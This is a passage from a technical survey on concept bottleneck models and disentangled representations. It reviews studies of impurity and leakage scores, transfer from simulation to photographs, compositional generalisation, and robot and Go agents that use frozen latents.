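| DCI disentanglement | higher | 99.99% | 99.50% |
| MIG | higher | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| SAP | higher | 48.7% | 48.8% |

Both sets give perfect concept accuracy, and the standard disentanglement scores barely distinguish them. MIG differs little between them partly because the researchers sorted the values into 20 bins, each about 0.05 wide, so all 16 slots fall into roughly the same bin.

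The oracle score rises clearly but understates the problem. A predictor that decoded every slot would have scored about 75%, so the small networks recovered only part of the hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the score is stable once these networks have at least 32 hidden units, but that was for models trained on dSprites, whose impurities may be easier to find. The pure set's niche score of 66.3% is above 50% because the concepts are correlated, so each one can be partly predicted from the others.

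A task head would need to react to differences of 0.003 to exploit this code, so training is unlikely to produce a case this extreme. But the case shows that a near-perfect disentanglement score cannot rule out hidden information.

### Equal task accuracy and unequal purity

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then compared trained models on dSprites, 3dshapes and a small table of synthetic numbers, using five random seeds for each. They turned every factor in the image sets into one yes-or-no concept, such as whether the object is in the left half of the image. The dSprites task had eight classes. The class depended on size and horizontal position for squares and ellipses, and on rotation and vertical position for hearts, so the five concepts determined it completely.

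The models fall into four groups by supervision:

- Concept bottlenecks and concept whitening learn from concept labels. Concept whitening decorrelates the outputs of one layer and aligns them with the concepts.
- Completeness-aware concept discovery and self-explaining neural networks look for useful concepts on their own, guided by task labels.
- Two image-pair autoencoders learn from weak supervision.
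- A VAE and a β-VAE learn from images alone.

A small network trained on each model's variables predicted the task labels about equally well for every model. The purity of the individual variables differed widely, however, and more supervision did not reliably make them purer. Bottlenecks had the lowest oracle impurity, as one would expect of models trained on the concepts used for scoring. But concept whitening, which used the same labels, was at least as impure as the unsupervised methods. The two methods guided by task labels were more impure than some of the autoencoders, which were trained without task labels.

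The two scores rank the autoencoders differently. Some of the unsupervised models had lower oracle impurity than the image-pair models, but the image-pair models had lower niche impurity. Their lower niche impurity seems to support Locatello and colleagues' claim that image pairs improve separation, though some of the improvement may come from lost information. A predictor given all the latents of an image-pair model recovered the concepts less accurately than one given all the latents of an unsupervised model.

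The oracle score also puts autoencoders at a disadvantage. The researchers matched each concept with a single latent, starting with the most predictable pair. An autoencoder that stores rotation in two latents, as the β-VAE did on dSprites, gets a worse score for missing information even if neither latent contains anything else. The ranking is good evidence that bottleneck units are easier to read one at a time, but weaker evidence that the autoencoders mix concepts together.

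### A background that reveals the class

In another experiment from the same study, accurate concepts did not lead to an accurate answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave a random 75% of the dSprites training images a background shade that depended on the class. The brightness was 0.1 times the class number, so class 0 stayed black and class 7 became light grey. They trained one bottleneck on these images and an identical one on the originals.

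During training, the model with shaded backgrounds had higher task accuracy than the other model and similar concept accuracy. On test images with the original black background, both models still predicted the concepts accurately, but the model trained with shades struggled to predict the class. This is surprising because the class depends only on the concepts. The concept values probably also encoded the background shade, which the task head had learned to use. Both impurity scores were higher for the model trained with shades, but they can reflect the shade only indirectly, because the shade indicates the class and the class depends on the other concepts.

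Only the images changed in this experiment, but the result also matters when the task changes. Someone who checks that the concepts are still accurate on new images may conclude that the whole model is sound, even though the failure here lies in how the old head used the concept values. Because the concepts themselves were right, a head retrained on black backgrounds with concept values rounded to yes or no could probably recover most of the lost accuracy.

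### Purity and the effect of corrections

Impurity also matters for control, because overwriting one concept's variable can erase information about another concept that the head relies on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the impurity to the training objective, which requires each variable to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information.

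Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two dSprites bottlenecks with similar task and concept accuracy. One passed probabilities to the head, and the other passed unbounded scores, which had caused problems for Koh and colleagues on birds. Correcting randomly chosen concepts raised task accuracy in the first model and lowered it considerably in the second, which also had higher impurity. Because the two models need different kinds of correction, which could have explained the difference, the researchers trained two more models with unbounded scores that differed only in the size of the head. Corrections helped the model with the larger head and harmed the one with the smaller head, which again had higher impurity.

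Two pairs of models are not many, and neither pair isolates impurity as the cause. Later studies also found cases in which the scores mislead:

- *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that the niche score tended to fall as other measures of leakage rose, the opposite of what it should do.
- *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compares networks with three and seven layers on images of two objects. The networks differed greatly in how far their concept predictions depended on irrelevant parts of the image, but both scores indicated no impurity. The scores look only at concept values and ignore where in the image the evidence came from.
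- *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out a consequence of using the true labels as the baseline. If two concepts almost always occur together in the data, a model that confuses them can still have low oracle impurity.

The last problem is serious for transfer because a new task may include images in which the two concepts occur separately. Researchers still use both scores, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

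The table brings together what each method needed in the two comparisons and where it fell short.

| Method | What it needs | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Concept labels on many images | Low concept accuracy with few labels; concept values that carried a background shade; harmful corrections with unbounded scores |
| Concept whitening | Concept labels | Individual variables as impure as those of unsupervised methods, or worse |
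| Concepts extracted from a trained network | A network trained on a task, plus about 500 labelled images | Concepts whose exact values the task did not need |
| Concepts discovered from task labels | Task labels, and a person to name the results | Poor match with the true concepts |
| Image-pair autoencoder | Pairs that differ in few factors, plus labels to read the latents | Factors that change few pixels; less information about the concepts overall |
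| Unsupervised autoencoder | Images, plus labels to read the latents | Information about one concept spread over several latents |

### Methods that join the families

The weaknesses in the table are partly complementary, which suggests combining the approaches. GlanceNets do this by tying each concept to its own latent. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) argue in *CoLiDR* that this is too rigid for photographs. "Black hair" and "blond hair" share everything that makes up hair, and a single factor such as blackness can contribute to both "black hair" and "beard".

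Their model therefore builds concepts out of latents. A β-VAE learns 64 latents for synthetic images or 512 for photographs, and a small network transforms each latent separately. Each concept is a weighted sum of the transformed latents, and a linear head predicts the answer from the annotated concepts. Another set of networks maps the concepts back to the latents, with a penalty for any mismatch. A person can then trace an answer to concepts and each concept to latents, although someone still has to name the latents.

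Combining the two approaches changed accuracy little. On dSprites, 3dshapes and celebrity photographs, CoLiDR, a concept bottleneck and a GlanceNet were within 1.4 percentage points of one another. On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the bottleneck was slightly more accurate (53.1%) than CoLiDR (52.1%) and the GlanceNet (51.7%). It also had the lowest concept error, at 33%, against 36% and 44%. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the small number of animal photographs and their cluttered backgrounds, which make the factors hard for a VAE to separate.

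CoLiDR did better in a test of where in an image the evidence for a concept comes from. For easily located concepts in the celebrity photographs, heatmaps of its two most important latents had an average overlap of 0.74 with the correct region, compared with 0.31 for the bottleneck's heatmaps. This supports the claim that its concepts depend on the right part of the face, but the test used familiar kinds of images and kept the task the same. The study used six different tasks on dSprites, but it reports only averages over them, and the last stage of training fits the whole model to the task.

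The same researchers focus on changes of task in *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024). They argue that the factors behind a set of images stay fixed while the useful concepts vary by task. For example, detecting a heart on the left calls for a concept that combines shape with horizontal position, while detecting one at the top calls for shape and vertical position. Their model learns the factors using factor labels, then learns a matrix that combines them into concepts for one task.

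They tested it on nine dSprites tasks and twelve 3dshapes tasks, each depending on two or three factors. The best version of the model identified 93% of the relevant factors in the two-factor dSprites tasks and 88% in the three-factor ones. Giving more weight to the task during training raised accuracy but made the latents match the true factors less well. At the chosen settings, the match was 0.77 on dSprites (1 is perfect), compared with 0.91 for a β-VAE trained with factor labels and no task. So even the fixed part of the model can lose some of its meaning when the task helps to train it. The concepts are new for each task, so a person would have to learn to read them again. The study also didn't compare the model with a concept bottleneck.

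"Disentangled" has a different meaning in some recent models. *Towards more holistic interpretability* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) describes a disentangled concept bottleneck that sorts a network's image filters into groups. Training makes filters respond similarly within a group and differently across groups. The method is not designed to recover the factors that generated the images.

Huang and colleagues tested an ordinary bottleneck and a grouped version on images of birds moved onto unrelated backgrounds. Task accuracy fell from 55.5% to 22.5% for the ordinary bottleneck and from 58.0% to 31.5% for the grouped one. Concept accuracy fell by about the same amount in both, from roughly 93–94% to 88–89%. Grouping therefore made the task predictions more robust without noticeably improving the robustness of the concept predictions. The test used only 200 bird images and kept the task the same.

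### The missing comparison after a change of task

No study since 2024 appears to have trained a disentangling autoencoder and a concept bottleneck once, frozen both, and compared them on a new task. Such a study could use the three tasks of Kazhdan and colleagues unchanged. An experimenter could train both models before choosing one of the tasks, then fit the same kind of head to each model, compare the models' variables with the true factors, and correct some of the variables to see whether the answers improve.

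*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark for concept bottlenecks, does not fill this gap because it includes no disentangling autoencoders. It compares five models trained with concept labels and five trained without them. Some of the models trained without labels use sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

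The benchmark borrows from disentanglement research. Its purity score, like MIG, compares the variable that best matches each concept with the second best. Like Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, Alshami and colleagues found that models with high concept and task accuracy can still leak information. Such models can also base their concepts on the wrong parts of the image. One test replaces a single attribute in synthetic pictures of birds and checks whether the model detects the new attribute and stops reporting the old one.

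## Moving disentangled representations to new images and to acting agents

In nearly all the disentanglement experiments so far, the training and test images were of the same kind. An owner may want to train the encoder on synthetic images, where she knows every factor, and then use it on photographs. Her labels for the latents carry over only if the latent that follows scale in the synthetic images also follows it in the photographs.

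### From simulation to photographs

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) introduced MPI3D, an image set for testing transfer from simulated to real images. A robot arm holds an object in front of a camera while seven factors vary: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and two joints of the arm. The set contains photographs of all 1,036,800 combinations, plus renderings of the same scenes from a realistic and a simplified simulation.

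The researchers trained 270 models with six unsupervised methods. Encoders trained on realistic or simplified renderings had clearly lower MIG scores on photographs than encoders tested on the kind of images they had trained on. The choice of method and settings transferred better. The configuration that did best on the realistic renderings beat a randomly chosen one on the photographs 72% of the time, and the best one on the simplified renderings did so 78% of the time (50% would mean no transfer). Simulation can therefore help someone decide how to train an encoder on photographs, but a person still has to identify the new encoder's latents from scratch.

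Unsupervised models rarely separate the factors well, so there may have been little disentanglement to transfer. But better initial separation does not prevent the loss. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020), the DEAR method, trained on the realistic renderings, had a FactorVAE score of 0.95 when tested on the renderings but only 0.49 when tested on the photographs.

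Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* that transfer depends heavily on whether the encoder has seen similar images before. They used a million simulated images and 1,809 photographs of a three-jointed robot finger and a cube in a bowl. Some factors are correlated because the finger cannot pass through the cube. Of the 1,080 models they trained, only those that learned from image pairs reached high disentanglement, and 29% of these scored above 99% on DCI disentanglement.

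Dittadi and colleagues then trained heads to predict the factors and tested them on images that differed from the heads' training data. When the encoder had seen all the cube colours but the head had seen only some, heads using more disentangled representations had lower error. This link was strong for boosted trees and mild for neural networks. When the test images were also new to the encoder, the link was weak for new cube colours and minor at best for photographs.

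By contrast, adding noise to the encoder's training images made no difference on familiar images but clearly improved predictions on unfamiliar ones. With this training, the heads located the cube in photographs with an average error below 5% of the cube's range on each axis.

Separate latents can help a head trained only on red objects, as in the earlier example, work on objects of a new colour, but only if the encoder still gives the other latents sensible values. An encoder that separates factors well in familiar images may still fail to do this for unfamiliar ones.

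### Which properties survive the move

In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) measured how much disentanglement remains when an encoder is applied to a new dataset. They trained encoders on pairs of images from a source dataset that differed in exactly one factor. They then applied the encoders to a target dataset, before and after fine-tuning them on its images without labels. They used boosted trees on all the latents to measure how well the factors could still be predicted, and on only the latent most closely associated with each factor to check whether that factor still had a latent of its own.

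To find these associations, they introduced a score called OMES (Overlap Multiple Encoding Scores). For all pairs that differ only in factor j, it compares the values of latent h for the first images with its values for the second images:

$$S_{hj} = 1 - \left|\operatorname{corr}\left(r_h^{1},\, r_h^{2}\right)\right|$$

A latent that ignores factor j has the same value for both images, so the correlation is 1 and the association S is 0. A latent that follows only factor j has unrelated values for the two images, so S is close to 1. The mixed feature a = z₁ + z₂ from the earlier example would have an association of about 0.5 with both scale and hue. OMES is a weighted average of an overlap part, which measures modularity (one factor per latent), and a multiple-encoding part, which measures compactness (one latent per factor). Both parts compare the associations with an ideal pattern in which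 one association is 1 and the rest are 0. The formula implies that, with n factors, the overlap part cannot fall below 1/n, its value when every latent responds fully to every factor.

The table shows four of the transfers, with percentages before and after fine-tuning. Coil contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, which the researchers also rotated and rescaled. RGB-D Objects contains photographs of household objects against cluttered backgrounds. Average accuracy depends on how many values each factor has, so accuracy can be compared within a row but not between targets.

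| Source and target | Accuracy, all latents | Accuracy, one latent | Overlap score | Lowest possible overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites to coloured dSprites | 68.1 → 71.3 | 57.8 → 58.5 | 61.0 → 62.6 | 16.7 |
| Coloured dSprites to 3dshapes | 55.3 → 71.5 | 40.3 → 45.6 | 30.6 → 31.4 | 16.7 |
| Coloured dSprites to Coil | 24.5 → 34.9 | 14.9 → 14.6 | 33.9 → 36.9 | 25.0 |
| Coloured dSprites to RGB-D Objects | 50.1 → 51.4 | 28.5 → 28.8 | 35.7 → 35.0 | 33.3 |

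Predictability was the property best preserved after transfer. Before any fine-tuning, trees using all the latents identified which of 51 household objects was in a photograph with 86.4% accuracy. They could not predict the viewing angle at all, which is unsurprising because the encoder was trained on flat shapes. The main experiments do not include an entangled encoder trained on the same source, so the high accuracy is not evidence that disentanglement helped.

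The encoding of each factor in a single latent transferred less well. With only one latent, accuracy on the 51 objects fell to 36.7%. Scale on Coil was an exception, with 33.2% accuracy from one latent and 38.6% from all of them. Fine-tuning on Coil raised average accuracy by ten percentage points for trees that used every latent, but not for those that used one. Fine-tuning therefore added information that a task head could use, but didn't make it easier for a person to find that information in any single latent.

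Modularity fell the most. The overlap score on RGB-D Objects is barely above its minimum, so almost every latent seems to respond to almost every factor. The test may account for part of this drop. If the background or lighting also differs between the two images in a pair, all the latents change and the score falls, even if the encoder separates the labelled factors.

Transfer depends on how similar the source and target are, and sharing the same factors is not enough. Using an encoder trained on plain dSprites, trees predicted horizontal position with 76.3% accuracy on the coloured version, but only 17.8% on a version with a noisy background. Fine-tuning raised the second figure to 45.7%. A richer source did not always help. Before fine-tuning, encoders trained on a simulated kitchen did worse on 3dshapes than those trained on coloured dSprites (44.9% versus 55.3%). Real photographs from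 Coil were no better than coloured dSprites as a source for the household objects. Dapueto and colleagues conclude that source and target need some structural similarity, but they do not yet have a way to measure it, so their results can't be used to predict how well a particular transfer will work.

They also conclude that fine-tuning never does harm, which is too strong. When they moved encoders from a black-and-white version of Coil to the original colour version, fine-tuning improved predictions but halved the DCI disentanglement score, from 10.4% to 5.1%.

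The single-latent test is also more lenient than the meaning test an owner needs, because Dapueto and colleagues chose the best latent for each factor again for every target. A good result therefore means that some latent follows scale in the new images, but it may not be the latent that followed scale before. Identifying that latent requires pairs of target images with a known difference, which are hard to collect for ordinary photographs.

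### New combinations of familiar values

Images can also be new because they combine familiar factor values in unfamiliar ways. For example, the training images might show hearts only on the left and other shapes everywhere, while the test images show hearts on the right. A model that represents shape and position separately seems likely to handle these images well.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this idea on models with different degrees of disentanglement, using easier and harder kinds of new combinations. Disentanglement was not enough for the harder kinds, even when Montero and colleagues replaced the learned latents with perfectly disentangled ones. A decoder can therefore receive the correct shape and position and still fail to draw the shape there.

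A decoder failure need not affect a task head, which uses only the latents. *Lost in Latent Space*, a 2022 follow-up by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, therefore distinguishes it from an encoder failure, which would assign the wrong latent values to a new combination. Those values would mislead both the head and a person reading the latents.

Evidence from networks without decoders suggests that this second problem is common. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image classifiers to identify the factors in six datasets, including dSprites, 3dshapes and MPI3D. They varied how closely the test combinations resembled the training ones, using a similarity index c, which is the minimum number of relevant factors that a test image must share with its closest training image.

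Suppose the relevant factors in 3dshapes are size, shape and object hue, and the test image shows a small blue cube. With c = 2, training includes images that match it on two factors, such as a small orange cube. With c = 1, the closest training image may match on only one. A network that stores size and shape as a single mixed code can pass the c = 2 test because it has already been trained on small cubes, an advantage it lacks when c = 1. Earlier studies used different values of c, which makes their results hard to compare. The new procedure also needs only one training run per model, whereas testing every pair of factors takes more runs as the number of factors grows.

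Most models were almost perfect on dSprites and 3dshapes when c was at least 2, but did poorly when c was 1. The amount and variety of training data stayed the same, so the difference comes from the similarity of the combinations. No model worked on factor values that were absent from training. Pretraining on a large collection of photographs generally made the results worse.

These classifiers learned from labels for every factor, much as the concept predictor in a concept bottleneck learns from concept labels, so the findings also apply to that predictor. It may predict concepts accurately on familiar combinations and still get them wrong on new ones.

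Camposampiero and colleagues had more success by separating the factors in the network's architecture. Using an independent network for each factor improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points over the best ordinary design, but made the model several times larger. They then built a smaller version with a separate first layer for each factor and shared layers after that. This version was at most 16% larger than a standard network and 23 points more accurate on average. On MPI3D, the standard network identified all the factors correctly in 41.6% of the test images, the smaller version in 54.0% and the independent networks in 70.8%, so even the best of these models got at least one factor wrong in more than a quarter of the images.

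### Robot policies trained on frozen latents

For an agent, the new task is to choose actions, which it does with a network called a policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, used the robot finger and cube described above. They trained 240 encoders with ten latents each, half of them on image pairs, then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them, either to reach the cube or to push it to a goal.

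The policies were trained on four cube colours. They were tested on other colours from the encoder's training data, colours new to the encoder, a sphere in place of the cube, and the real robot. Because the policies received the joint angles directly, the reaching task required little information from the latents beyond the cube's position. According to the theory in the earlier sections, a task that depends on so few factors should favour separate latents.

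The results gave little support for this. Some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success in reaching the cube when the colours were in the encoder's training data, but none did when the colours were new to it. The weak correlation disappeared when the researchers compared encoders from which a small network could predict the factors equally well, as had also happened with the abstract reasoning puzzles.

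Träuble and colleagues repeated all the training with an L1 penalty on the policy's first layer, to give the policies an incentive to use few latents. The penalty made the policies more robust, but disentanglement still had no clear link to success. This is stronger evidence than the puzzle experiments provide, because the networks there had no such incentive. However, each reaching policy trained for 400,000 steps, and the theory predicts the largest benefit when data are scarce, which this study did not test.

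A better predictor of success was how accurately a small network could recover the factors, especially the cube's position and rotation, from images with a similar change. Measuring this takes only a few labelled images. It is also a partial check on whether the latents keep their meaning. High accuracy shows that a fixed predictor can still recover the cube's position from the latents as a group, but not that any single latent represents it.

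Träuble and colleagues used this measure to choose 50 policies for the real robot and tested them on green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube without further training. In simulation, policies facing a sphere in one of the training colours had an average success score of 95%. Robust behaviour therefore did not depend on separate latents. Training the encoders with noisy images also helped with unfamiliar test images, as it had for Dittadi and colleagues.

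### Robustness from associative memory

A more recent robot study, *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Batra and Sukhatme, 2025), reports much larger gains, but it combines disentanglement with an associative memory. The study uses ALDA, which gives each latent a short list of learned values. When an image produces an unfamiliar value, the memory pulls it towards the listed values before it reaches the policy. The researchers added ALDA to a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones.

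They trained this system and two others on 200 human demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a red cube. The table shows the percentage of successes in 20 attempts per condition. ACT is another method that learns from demonstrations.

| Change in the scene | Diffusion policy with ALDA | Diffusion policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Overhead lights on | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Flashlight from the left | 70 | 0 | 55 |
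| Flashlight from the middle or right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey cube | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Other objects in view | 60 | 0 | 0 |

ALDA adds separate latents, a decoder that redraws the image, and the memory, but these comparisons do not test them individually. Batra and Sukhatme argue that the memory works because the latents are separate, so correcting an unfamiliar colour leaves the cube's position unchanged. This explanation fits one of their failures, in which changing the table's colour in simulation made performance collapse almost completely. They suspect the model had not separated table colour from object colour because the two had not varied independently in training. Varying the table colour during training reduced the problem, so the benefit also depends on the training data.

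Other results show limits to the benefits of disentanglement. On a simpler task, pushing a cube in simulation, the diffusion policy did about as well without ALDA. ALDA also gave almost no protection against a rotated camera. When the researchers rotated the images in steps of 45 degrees, a version trained by reinforcement learning picked up the cube 1.8% of the time. A separate fine-tuning procedure for rotations raised this to 97.4%.

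The memory can also help the robot succeed while making the latents inaccurate. If it replaces a cube's unfamiliar grey with the familiar red, the robot can act as it did in training, but a person who reads the colour latent will conclude that the cube is red. Batra and Sukhatme measured whether the arm succeeded, but not whether the latents described the scene correctly.

### World models that move to a new task

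The robot studies above changed the appearance of the scene but kept the same task. In *Disentangled World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also change the task. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, which lets an agent practise on predicted scenes. The researchers first train a video model with a β-VAE encoder on a million frames from one control task, without action or reward information. They then train a world model for another task and penalise differences between its latents and those of the video model, a technique called distillation, weakening the penalty as training proceeds.

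One transfer goes from a flat arm with two joints to a robot arm that pushes an object and needs seven action values instead of two. Another goes from the same flat arm to a simulated cheetah that has to run. On the cheetah task, the new method earned an average return of 817, compared with 662 for DreamerV3, a strong world-model agent. On opening a drawer with an unfamiliar surface texture, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the better of two rivals.

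The million extra frames could explain some of this advantage, so the tests that remove one component at a time are more informative. In a transfer from a walking figure to the cheetah, removing distillation slowed learning, especially early on, and removing the penalties meant to encourage disentanglement made learning less efficient. Pretraining also helped on its own. An ordinary world model pretrained on the source videos came second in the main comparison, though it lost much of its advantage when source and target differed greatly.

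The gain from the disentanglement penalty is the best evidence in these agent studies that training for disentanglement helps on a different task. But the penalty is the β-VAE's KL term, so it may have helped just by limiting the information in the latents. Wang and colleagues checked separation by changing one latent at a time and inspecting the resulting images, but they give no disentanglement scores. Individual latents seem to control recognisable properties in both the source videos and the object-pushing task, though the images do not establish that a latent kept its meaning from one to the other. Distillation might encourage latents to keep their meaning, since it ties the new latents to the old ones. The researchers could test this by comparing what each latent controls before and after the transfer.

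### Concepts passed between Go players

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) transfers discrete concepts between agents, but the task stays the same. All three agents play Go on a seven-by-seven board against the program GnuGo. One learned with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, another with DQN, and the third by imitating GnuGo's moves.

The method sorts each agent's internal activity into 64 clusters, which it treats as concepts, and trains a policy that takes only the current cluster's index as input. To transfer a policy, it matches source and target clusters one-to-one, pairing those whose centres have the most similar directions. The target agent's encoder then assigns board positions to clusters, and the source agent's policy chooses the moves.

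Two of the six transfers clearly worked. The DQN agent's encoder won 69.5% of games when paired with the PPO agent's policy and 76.4% with the imitator's, while random play won 3.5%. In the PPO transfer, skipping the matching step reduced wins to 9.2%. Pravetz attributes success mainly to the strength of the source policy, because similarity between matched clusters did not predict the results.

Win rates are a poor guide to whether the concepts kept their meaning. A simpler matching rule sent all 64 source concepts to a single target concept, so the agent followed one fixed choice of action regardless of the position, yet it won 97.2% of its games. Randomly paired clusters won 48% on average, with individual runs ranging from 0% to 96%, and the difference from the proper matching was not statistically significant.

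Pravetz also tested control by replacing the current cluster with another, which changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. This confirms that the clusters affect the policy, as they must, since they are its only input. It does not show that the new move was right for the new concept. The clusters have no names, and nobody checked whether matched clusters stood for similar situations on the board.

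The same procedure failed on the video game Breakout. Even before any transfer, the PPO agent's average reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play, when its policy had to rely on clusters. The clusters grouped images that looked alike, but the right action depended on which way the ball was moving.

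## Measurements of extra information in concept layers

Each unit in a concept bottleneck is named after a concept, but leakage can make it encode information beyond that concept. This matters most when someone builds a new task head on an existing concept layer, because the new head can use any information the layer contains.

### How task labels get into a concept's value

Suppose a bottleneck on 3dshapes includes the concepts "round" and "blue" but not "large". Half the objects are round, half are large, and the two properties are independent. The first task's label is 1 only for objects that are both large and round. If the "round" unit encodes only roundness, the head can do no better than chance at predicting the label of a round object.

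Joint training, which fits the concepts and the answer together, can get around this. It can score the concept "round" at 0.99 for large round objects, 0.90 for small round objects and 0.05 for all other objects. Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy stays at 100%. A head with a cut-off at 0.95 then predicts every label correctly.

The training objective rewards this arrangement. Lowering the value for small round objects from 0.99 to 0.90 adds about 0.05 to the average concept loss on round objects, while the loss on their answers can fall by up to 0.69. The arrangement therefore lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 14. Even then, a narrower gap, such as 0.98 and 0.99, would lower the total loss if the head can use large weights. If "large" were on the list of concepts, the head could get the size from that concept's unit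 and would not need the gap.

Suppose the owner freezes this layer and trains a new head. If the new task is to decide whether an object is both round and blue, the extra signal does no harm, because any cut-off on "round" between 0.05 and 0.90 works. If the task is to decide whether the object is large, a cut-off at 0.95 on the "round" unit gives the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a layer without leakage. But the head's only weight is on "round", so a reader would wrongly conclude that round objects tend to be large.

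Corrections can also introduce errors. Suppose that on the first task the model misses a small round object and gives it a value of 0.05. The model's answer, 0, is right. If a person then corrects "round" to 1, the value passes the cut-off and the answer becomes wrong.

Soon after concept bottlenecks appeared, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that jointly and sequentially trained models both tend to store extra information about the input. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), they also showed that a model can predict a concept accurately from unrelated parts of the image. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a head can use continuous concept values to learn about other concepts or the label. Sequential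 training leaks information even though the concept predictor is never trained on the task labels. This may happen because the predictor is less confident about small round objects, which are harder to see, and the head can learn to use that difference.

### Scores for two kinds of leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, by Parisini and colleagues, proposes separate scores for extra information about the label and about other concepts. Both use mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy, H, which measures the uncertainty itself. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i compares the model's value ĉ with the true value c:

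$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the example above, the leaky "round" value determines the label completely, while true roundness removes only 38% of the uncertainty about it. The score for that unit is therefore 0.62. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes a similar comparison for each pair of concepts. It uses N, the pair's mutual information divided by the square root of the product of their entropies:

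$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\right)$$

ICL would be 0 for "round" and "blue" here, because neither value helps predict the other. ICL compares only listed concepts, so it cannot detect that "round" also encodes size.

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on two 3dshapes bottlenecks, trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, that both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy. When they replaced all the concept values with the true ones, the λ = 0.1 model stayed as accurate as a head trained on true concepts, while the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 percentage points short. Both leakage scores were higher for the λ = 0.01 model.

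Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the oracle impurity score described earlier. On bird photographs, the correlations were 0.72 for CTL, 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for the oracle score. CTL is thus a useful warning, but where its correlation was weakest, it explained only about a quarter of the variation. The comparison also replaces all the concepts at once, which a person using the model would rarely do.

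The same study examined what makes leakage worse:

- **Incomplete lists.** Removing concepts reduced the accuracy of a head trained on true concepts from 100% to 66% on 3dshapes and 84% on birds. Leakage was higher with the shorter lists in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **Heads that are too simple.** When the label was a nonlinear function of the concepts, models with linear heads leaked more in seven of nine comparisons. A linear head is easy to read, but on a task like XOR it encourages training to put the missing calculation into the concept values.
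- **Values with too much room.** Models that passed unbounded scores to the head leaked more than models that passed probabilities. Raising λ reduced leakage in both, but not to zero.

Models that round each concept to 0 or 1, and whose concept predictor and head are trained separately, scored close to zero, as they should.

A low CTL score is reassuring only if the model predicts the label from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.0017 for an energy-based model, from one training run each. The energy-based model scores near zero because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

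*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses more direct tests. In one, the researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so the labels carry no information about the image or the answer, and then retrain the model. If the model is still accurate, information must be reaching the head by another route. The researchers found strong leakage in a bottleneck that obtains its concepts without hand labelling, because the head could decode the class from continuous concept values.

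### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For every image, the network computes one vector for the concept being present, v⁺, and another for it being absent, v⁻. It mixes them according to the predicted probability p that the concept is present:

$$v = p\,v^{+} + (1-p)\,v^{-}$$

The concept loss applies only to p, so the vectors can store other information about the image. If a person corrects the concept to "present", the head receives v⁺, which still contains whatever else the network stored there.

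Parisini and colleagues found that models were more accurate on the task when their vectors contained more information about the label, while concept accuracy did not predict task accuracy. They also cite an earlier result that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left species accuracy essentially unchanged. The remaining vectors must have carried most of the information the missing concepts would have provided.

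Stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts. In ordinary bottlenecks, it reduced both kinds of leakage.

Good results under intervention can be misleading for these models. Training includes simulated corrections, which select whichever of a concept's two vectors matches its true value. On bird data and one synthetic dataset, that vector contained more information about the label than the other did. A correction can therefore improve the answer by giving the head more information about the label, even if the head makes little use of the concept itself. A head for a different task would also receive this information about the old labels.

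### Penalties on extra information

To keep other information out of the concept units, Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the usual objective. For each training example, their minimal concept bottleneck model maximises

$$\log q(y \mid z) + \beta \sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) - \gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\left(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\right)$$

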